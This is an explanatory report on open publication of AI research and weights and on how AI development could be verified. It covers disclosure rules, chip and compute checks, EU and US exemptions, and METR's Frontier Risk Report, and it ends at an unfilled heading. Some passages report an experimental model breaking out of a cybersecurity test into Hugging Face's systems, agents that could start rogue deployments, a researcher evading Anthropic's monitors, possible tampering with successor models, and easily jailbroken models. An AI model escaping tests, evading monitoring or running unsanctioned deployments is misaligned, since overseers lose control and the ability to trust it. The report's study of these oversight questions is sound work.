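# Open publication of AI research and weights, and the verification of AI development

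## What is made public, what is verified, and when a check adds information

AI developers make much of their work public without being legally required to. They publish research papers, and some put finished models online for anyone to download. Other facts become public against their wishes. Governments and researchers have also proposed formal rules that would require developers to report on what they build and allow outsiders to check the reports, and some places have adopted such rules. Where rivals can already read the papers and run the models, inspectors may have little left to find out. The public material may also help inspectors decide where to look, and it may spread the capabilities that the rules are meant to limit. How these effects balance depends on what the public material contains and what a check could add to it.

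### Papers, weights and leaks

Open publication is a developer's voluntary release of research papers, code or methods to the public. In early 2026, the most popular papers on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, came largely from the Chinese organisations ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. A competitor who reads such a paper learns a method, but perhaps not enough to reproduce the result. Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that neural network results can be hard to reproduce from the paper alone because the settings take skill to tune and the hardware differs.

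A model's weights are the numerical parameters that define its behaviour, and training them is very expensive. A developer that offers open weights lets anyone download them. Amazon (2026) did so on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work, which customers can run on their own machines and adapt with their own data.

The term "open weights" implies less disclosure than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in science, open source means that code, data and methods are all public. An open-weight release often leaves out the training data or the full code, so users can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the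 usual definition of open source. Mozilla does give an example of a fuller release, by a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

A leak is information that becomes public without the developer's permission, through an insider, a thief, a victim or an accident. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

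### Disclosure and verification regimes

A disclosure regime is a set of rules that require developers to report specified facts to a regulator, another state or the public. President Biden created one in the United States in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Under a verification regime, one party checks whether another's reports are true and whether it keeps its commitments. Under nuclear safeguards, the familiar case, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants and compare the material they find with the accounts the state has filed. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a panel of independent scientists sketches something similar for AI. A developer would notify its government or an international body before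 training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, given considerable political will and some participation from the countries under inspection.

Such a regime might check six things:

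- Chips and their use: how many advanced AI chips a developer or a state holds, where they are, and whether they are training a new model or serving users.
- Training compute: the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. A rule may apply only above a set quantity, known as a compute threshold.
- Training data: what the model learned from, and where that material came from.
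- Capabilities: what the model can do, for instance in breaking into computer systems.
- Safety practice: whether the developer ran the tests and applied the safeguards that it announced.
- Internal models: systems that a company uses on its own premises and has not released, or never will.

Chips are the easiest of these to check, because they are physical objects that need large buildings and a lot of electricity, and the Scientific Advisory Board adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Training compute can also be counted, but better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. A model's inner workings are among the hardest to check. The Board judges that current techniques can't reliably verify them to another party, and says that even developers struggle to verify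 many properties of their own models.

### Four things a regime can add to the public record

A check most clearly adds information when it obtains something nobody published. A regulator can demand the data recipe that Mozilla could not find in any of the sixteen releases it examined, or a description of a model the company never released. It can also demand safety results, which can stay private even when the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of early 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit the company to publishing one.

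Publishing information does not prove that it is true, because a company can publish a great deal and still be wrong or dishonest. The Scientific Advisory Board observes that the rules and initiatives of the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting requirements, and holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Özcan and colleagues complained in July 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify whether developers applied their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. In the late 2026 newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI now allows at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within the company. This is a form of confidential access, in which chosen inspectors see private information that is not published in full.

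Verifiers also need assurance that nothing is missing. Truthful papers about a company's models do not show that it has no others. Krakovna wrote in 2016 that it is rather difficult to verify how much of its technical information an organisation is sharing. For a treaty, the worry is a covert project, meaning AI development that one party hides from the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors would have to account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to violate an agreement. Voluntary publication helps little with either task, because a party with something to hide chooses what to publish.

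Finally, a check can provide information earlier than publication does. Open weights appear after training has finished, and often after months of testing and internal use. If a rule limits what a developer may train, evidence that comes with the release comes too late to prevent a violation. It may also come too late for a remedy, since a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. The Scientific Advisory Board's scheme would provide the information before the training run, when a government could still object.

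Disclosure rules alone can get more facts published sooner. Proving that those facts are true and complete requires someone to check, and the public record is weakest on both points because the people who write it choose what to include.

### When a check adds information: an illustration

A check adds information if it changes a well-informed outsider's estimate of whether somebody is keeping a rule. An example with invented numbers makes this precise.

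Suppose that a treaty forbids training above a compute threshold, and that an outsider puts the chance that a certain state is violating it at 10%. The outsider follows the public record: papers, released models, leaks. If the state is violating the treaty, there is still a 0.70 probability that no sign of it appears in public. If the state is complying, that probability is 0.95; the remaining 0.05 allows for false alarms. No sign appears. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

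(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.070 ÷ 0.925 = 7.6%

The silence has lowered the estimate only from 10% to 7.6%, because a violator would probably have stayed hidden anyway.

Now independent inspectors visit and find nothing. They would miss a real violation with probability 0.20, and they would find nothing in a compliant state with probability 0.95. The same formula, starting from 7.6%, gives:

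(0.076 × 0.20) ÷ (0.076 × 0.20 + 0.924 × 0.95) = 1.7%

Suppose instead that the inspectors only reread the same papers, run the same downloaded models and write a summary. The outsider already knows that this material holds no sign of a violation, so the inspectors will find none whether or not the state is cheating. However careful or expensive their work, their report is equally likely in both cases, so it adds no information and the estimate stays at 7.6%.

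The example also shows what it means for openness to be a substitute for a regime, namely that it makes the regime's checks less useful. With no public record at all, the clean inspection would have taken the estimate from 10% to 2.3%, a fall of 7.7 percentage points. After the outsider has consulted the public record, the same inspection removes 5.9 points, since less doubt was left to remove. If developers published so much that inspectors could see nothing further, the inspection would turn into rereading and remove none. Openness would then have replaced inspection entirely, and the outsider could save the expense. (In that world the public record would also be far better at exposing violations than the one assumed here.)

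Openness is a complement to verification if it makes the checks more useful, as a leak can. Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper where an undeclared data centre is. In the example's terms, this is a public sign that appears with probability 0.30 if there is a violation and 0.05 if there is not, so it raises the estimated probability of a violation from 10% to 40%. That is too high for an outsider to ignore, but not enough to act on without other evidence. Inspectors who didn't know about the leak and made their usual rounds would still miss a violation one time in five, and a clean report from them would leave the estimate at 12%. Inspectors who go to the named building might miss one time in twenty. If they find nothing, the estimate drops to 3.4%, and if they find something, it rises to 93%.

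The example assumes that inspectors are equally likely to miss a violation whether or not the public record shows a sign of it. This favors the inspectors, because a state careful enough to keep a project out of the papers and the press may well be good at deceiving visitors too. If inspectors would miss half of such well-hidden violations, their clean report lowers the estimate only from 7.6% to 4.1%. An inspection is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the public record does, for example because it counts chips or measures electricity, while the public record consists of what people chose to write.

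### Who releases what in late 2026

How much outsiders can learn from public material differs greatly between companies and between countries. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can send them questions over the internet, but the weights stay with the developer. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 65 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Users also ranked American models higher in blind votes on the website Arena. In its ranking for 23 to 29 November, Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the top ten places and the best Chinese model came 22nd, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

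The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. In Amazon's results for DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

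Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and cites *The ATOM Report* (2026), which relies mainly on counts of downloads and derived models on Hugging Face. These counts measure popularity rather than ability, but model size supports the claim. In every month from January to July 2026, the largest open model came from a Chinese laboratory, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which reports on Hugging Face's summer survey. Most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters in those months were Chinese models that American firms had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to run on their own chips.

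The division by country has exceptions on both sides. In March, Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission of the US Congress, that most Chinese laboratories publish both code and weights, but Alibaba has since kept the larger Qwen 4 closed. In the United States, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection have released open models, as Amazon has, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

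Closed developers also publish, on subjects they choose. In late 2026 OpenAI released a series of internal measurements of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training refines it. The series includes an unreleased model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but argued that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The figures are self-reported, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they leave out all the later training, "at least half the picture", and that differences in data and method make such scores hard to compare between companies.

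## The case that open releases can do much of the checking

Outsiders can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and check Moonshot's figures themselves, but they have to take OpenAI's perplexity figures on trust. The argument that openness could take over some of the checking from a formal verification regime starts from this difference.

### What rival states could check without trusting each other

In a June 2026 article for the online magazine The Wire China, Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper applied the point to the United States and China. If one country wants to know whether the other's closed model meets a safety standard, it must either believe the developer or get access through an arrangement both governments accept, such as a secure facility for inspectors. Loke and Casper argue that an open-weight model requires neither blind trust nor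 special infrastructure. Its parameters are public, so researchers anywhere can inspect and evaluate it and check whether it complies with a standard.

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed that no released model may give usable help with making a pathogen. Laboratories in each country could download the other country's models and run the agreed test. They could confirm that they had tested the same model by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. The delivery company DoorDash already validates model files this way, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). If the laboratories disagreed about the result, a third country could repeat the test. Because inspectors would be testing the public version, the developer could not show them a safer one.

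Loke and Casper also think both governments have reasons to cooperate. Each sees open models as valuable to its economy, and a serious incident could turn the public in either country against open models. A think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has already evaluated 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper would start with a working group of technical experts from the two countries. If that went well, the group could develop shared standards for high-risk open models, and later "red lines" for both open and closed ones.

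Openness would therefore replace only one part of a verification regime, negotiated access. Governments would still have to agree on a standard, and somebody would still have to run the tests. Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side may be tempted to use safety standards to hurt the other's companies. They also note that open models have consistently been a few months behind the closed frontier. Rivals cannot download the most capable systems, so red lines for those systems would raise the problem of trust again.

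### Many testers, and capabilities that spread anyway

Another argument is that a public model gets more scrutiny than any inspectorate could give it. Özcan and colleagues report that some developers release weights partly because they believe public scrutiny finds safety problems more thoroughly than internal testing alone. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and other Silicon Valley leaders say open-weight models help make AI more secure.

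Closed developers can choose who tests their models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, says that some providers offer special access to researchers who work on cyber defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Researchers don't need anyone's permission to test an open model, and they may find things that the developer would rather not publish. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) than American ones. Several also wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

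Open models can also help outsiders investigate closed ones. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from examining some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

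A third argument is that restricting models achieves little because capabilities spread anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from obtaining comparable capabilities. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

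Keeping a model closed may not stop others from copying its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which can recreate some of its abilities without access to its weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of improperly extracting data from American models in this way. If he is right, a company can lose part of its lead without publishing anything.

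This third argument supports open checking less than the other two do. If capabilities spread anyway, the downsides of openness are smaller than they seem, but that doesn't mean anybody has checked anything. Stoica and Peng are also talking about models that are already public, and their point is weaker for a model that is still on its developer's servers. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks they underrate bans even on public models. Users generally get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He concedes that it cannot easily reach facilities abroad, and he wants cooperation with China to deal with those.

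### The EU's exemption for open-source models

European law already accepts publication in place of some formal disclosure. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, but *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lifts two of these duties for models under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

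| Duty under Article 53 | Free and open-source model | The same, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, for authorities that request it | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
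| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Applies | Applies |

The legislators gave their reasons in *Recital 104*, one of the non-binding explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. They exempted open models from transparency requirements on the grounds that these models are already transparent. But an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so they kept the duties on those two subjects. This is close to the idea of openness as a substitute, since the Act excuses developers from providing information that publication already supplies but still requires the rest.

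The match is imperfect, however. The technical documentation covers how the provider tested the model and what it found, but a provider can qualify for the exemption without publishing either. Authorities then lose their specific right to request those results even if the provider hasn't published them. They may still get some of this information through the general duty to cooperate.

The EU also had a reason for its open-source exemptions that is unrelated to checking. The European Commission's summary of its guidelines for providers describes the exemptions as a way to promote transparency and innovation, and Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* likewise attributes them to the value of open source for research, innovation and economic growth. The reach of the exemptions is somewhat uncertain. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out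 that the Act does not define "open source", which leaves the Commission some flexibility in enforcement.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The legislators wrote in the recital that transparency and an open-source licence are not enough to excuse a provider of such a model from its obligations. They did not explain why, but the extra duties for these models suggest a reason. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the provider must run adversarial tests, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Public weights let other people run tests, but they don't require anyone to do so or to fix the problems the tests find.

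### The American testing exemption

In the United States, open-weight models received a broader exemption, for different reasons. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which the government tests advanced models before release. On 4 August, White House officials reportedly told AI companies at a private meeting that the programme would exclude open-weight models.

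All the accounts rely on unnamed people. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who described an exemption for open models in general. Bloomberg's sources, in the report The Straits Times carried, spoke of Chinese open-weight models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American ones were exempt. The White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, and had no plans to publish the framework.

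None of these reports lists verifiability as a reason for the exemption. One likely reason is capability. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe a framework that concentrates on the cybersecurity risks of the best American models, which open models did not yet match. Xinhua (2026), in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, adds that exempt models might still face review later if their capabilities jumped, which suggests that the government was not treating openness as a safeguard in itself. Another likely reason is industrial policy. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at the time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. MacCarthy suspects that a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association also contributed. All three reasons would apply even if outsiders could not test open models.

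The exemption may also have been short-lived. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cited sources who said that by November the administration was considering a different kind of rule, which would require American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage reliance on the models without a ban.

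### What the APEC ministers agreed

The United States and China agreed on some common language about open-source AI in July 2026. Digital and AI ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose 21 members include both countries, met in Chengdu and issued a joint statement on 23 July. In it, APEC (2026) encouraged its members to support open-source AI that has "strong security assurance" during both development and use, and to respect data protection and intellectual property. Members repeated the sentence the next day in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

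Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called the statement the first APEC statement on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the phrase about security assurance gives hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before they adopt them. The phrase could be used that way, but the ministers did not define it, name anyone to provide the assurance, or create or lift any duty. The statement supports Loke and Casper's claim that the two governments share an interest in open models, but it leaves the checking to future agreements.

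### Missing evaluations, and whether outsiders can supply them

The main objection to relying on openness is that open releases often arrive without safety evaluations comparable to those that more careful developers carry out. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, makes this argument, and its clearest case dates from the summer of 2025. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing and trained it further to perform malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands. It released the model after concluding that the danger was not substantially greater than that of existing models. Within weeks, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, so the public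 had to take the companies' word for any judgement that the models were safe.

One reply is that outsiders can run the missing evaluations themselves. Özcan and colleagues grant that open weights let independent researchers study and stress-test models. This reply applies especially well to the kind of test that OpenAI ran. People have already posted thousands of versions of open models on Hugging Face with the safety guardrails removed, so evaluators learn little about what a malicious user could do if they test only the original model. Anyone with the weights, some computing power and the relevant expertise can remove the guardrails and measure what the model can do without them. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer lets them.

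Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders test it but doesn't ensure that they will. The US government's testing centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Also, not everyone who can download the weights is able to test for the most dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and use classified data, which a university group would not have.

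Testers may miss some problems no matter how many people examine a model. A congressional report of November 2026 cautioned that ordinary security evaluations might not detect problems in Chinese open-weight models. Uren finds this unpersuasive as a complaint about Chinese models, since the same is probably true of any AI system. The risk of missed problems is still a reason not to treat a clean test as proof of safety. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Someone who tests only the weights will not learn how a particular company has set up those permissions and that environment.

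Timing is a more serious problem for the reply, because outsiders can start testing only after the release. Testing then still helps a company choosing a model or a government deciding what to allow on its networks, but it cannot keep a dangerous model from spreading. MacCarthy therefore wants open models to go through the same review before release as closed ones. The Manhattan Institute, which favours more American open releases, also proposes a check before release. Under its plan, leading laboratories would receive legal protection to cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

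## The case for confidential access by inspectors

Evaluators who test a model before release have to see it while it is still private. Supporters of confidential access would also let inspectors see other private material, such as training records, monitoring systems and models that may never reach customers. The inspectors would report their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they could safely reveal.

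### Why important facts stay private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, including facts about compute and training. Anthropic compares its solution to bank supervision, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, while Anthropic picks its own evaluators.

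Developers' secrecy matters more if, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, outsiders can't find the main dangers by testing finished models. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out that a model may do harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo adds that the Hugging Face break-in arose during development, long before the final version that outsiders usually test. People who download a model's weights learn very little about how its developer used or monitored it before release.

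### Six layers of checks on large data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, sets out how rival states might check each other's AI work confidentially. The design covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. It has to work even against a state determined to hide a violation, without exposing models, data or code to theft.

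A developer first declares which models, data and code it ran on its chips, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. Inspectors then check that the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, and that they have the properties the rule requires. For example, a rule might require a model to pass a test of how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors must also rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

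Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
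| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters measure activity, and secure computers check the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through confidential channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
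| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The sensors could catch a false declaration without revealing a model. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and its owner declares that over 90 days it trained one model, using 14 million chip-hours. The chips could have run for up to 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours in that time. If the power meters indicate that every chip was busy throughout, 7.6 million chip-hours are unexplained, and the inspectors can ask the owner about them. A secure computer could check the declared 14 million by repeating a sample of the training and comparing the results with the developer's records. The inspectors would learn whether the two matched, but the weights, data and code would stay on that computer.

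Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Using several protects against the failure of any one, since a state that has bribed or frightened its engineers into silence still has to evade the power meters. But the layers that are ready now are not the most dependable. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. It will probably remain possible to get around the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors until researchers solve many problems.

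Baker and colleagues give public sources a small part in this design, listing open-source information alongside satellite images as "less robust" supplements to the six layers. Inspectors may learn from a published paper which training methods to expect, but they can't learn from it what a particular set of chips did last month.

They also warn that verification could do harm by leaking secrets, slowing innovation or concentrating power. One of their safeguards is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Even a perfect check can only establish that a developer followed a technical rule, such as a limit on training compute, not that the rule reduces the danger.

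### A data centre that both sides trust

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, asked which AI agreements states could verify. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers could train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover.

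Even so, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within about five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and no army wants to let a rival inspect them.

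Harack and colleagues, in a study produced by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, note that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. They therefore propose that the state under inspection install narrow-purpose verification hardware in its data centres to supply evidence about the computing done there. The two sides would also create a mutually verified data centre, whose machines both trust, to test whether the evidence fits the claim that the state has followed the agreed rules. The other side would receive the answer without seeing the models or data.

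Some of the technology already exists. In confidential computing, a chip processes data in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. The Oxford researchers say that recent Nvidia chips offer this for low-sensitivity work. For extremely sensitive work, states would first have to invest heavily in data centre security. A more optimistic article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes a pilot by the privacy organisation OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argues that companies and oversight bodies could use the same approach at scale now.

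The Oxford design relies on outside observation only for a broad picture of a rival's computing resources. Harack and colleagues say that techniques a state can use without its rival's cooperation, such as satellite imagery and intelligence, help it estimate how many chips or how much power infrastructure the rival is acquiring. These techniques are of limited use for checking rules about the rival's computing, because the details are not reliably available from outside. Published papers would presumably have a similar role.

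The two designs differ on how much computing inspectors have to cover. Baker and colleagues leave out small projects, which limits cost and intrusion. Harack and colleagues assume that developers could spread a large training run over many small data centres, so verification would have to cover those too. If that assumption is right, confidential inspection becomes considerably more expensive, because many more buildings need the equipment.

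### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It first turns broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, then discusses three complementary ways to check them, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

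In this scheme, a developer declares the claim itself. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of such claims. A developer might say that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones, that the model on those chips is the one that passed an agreed test, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the idea, would let outsiders check only a narrow set of claims. The weights, the training and customer data, and the test questions would stay private.

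Under oversight, people examine the evidence, as auditors do, and secrets are safe only if those people keep them. Proof would rely on mathematics. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Such a proof protects secrets better than a promise does, but it covers only the statement it was built for. For example, a proof that one model passed a test gives no information about a second model that the developer never declared.

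Infrastructure would mean equipment in the data centre. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of their work to check it against the declaration. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures. These are small experiments. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry.

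If this reading of the three approaches is right, none of them requires a developer to publish anything. Public papers could still help the two governments decide which claims to check.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Governments do not yet routinely use any of these designs with each other. The best available test of confidential access comes from the AI industry, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined four companies in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

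Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI within the company, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private facts METR could disclose in its public report.

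They had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies kept two other protections:

- A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- A company could remove or anonymise any private information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

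METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it robust against a serious company effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

Some of the evidence was already public, and a careful outsider could have gathered much of it without special access. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the assessment drew on benchmark results, public information about how AI performs in real work, and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests. METR also evaluated models that anyone could use.

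The private evidence included incidents that companies had not published and their descriptions of how they monitored their agents. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that current models would find this very hard, partly because wider monitoring would have caught him while he was still planning. METR discussed some of those findings publicly for the first time in the report.

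METR also learned that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which makes it more likely that monitors can catch bad intentions. METR calls this point crucial. The evidence for it is largely what the companies said about their own systems, although METR also measured how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

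The clearest new information in METR's executive summary was about how companies used and monitored their models. METR does not claim there that the internal models were much stronger than the ones the public already knew about, and it says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It does say that its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. That counts in favour of such access if a check is judged by whether it changes an informed outsider's estimate.

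The withdrawal rule counts against the pilot. If a company with embarrassing findings could leave unnoticed, readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then dropped out. The four that remained may also have stayed because their findings were tolerable. METR acknowledges this weakness and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed against redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. A commenter on the summary argued that an evaluator in this position needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

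### What METR could not ask

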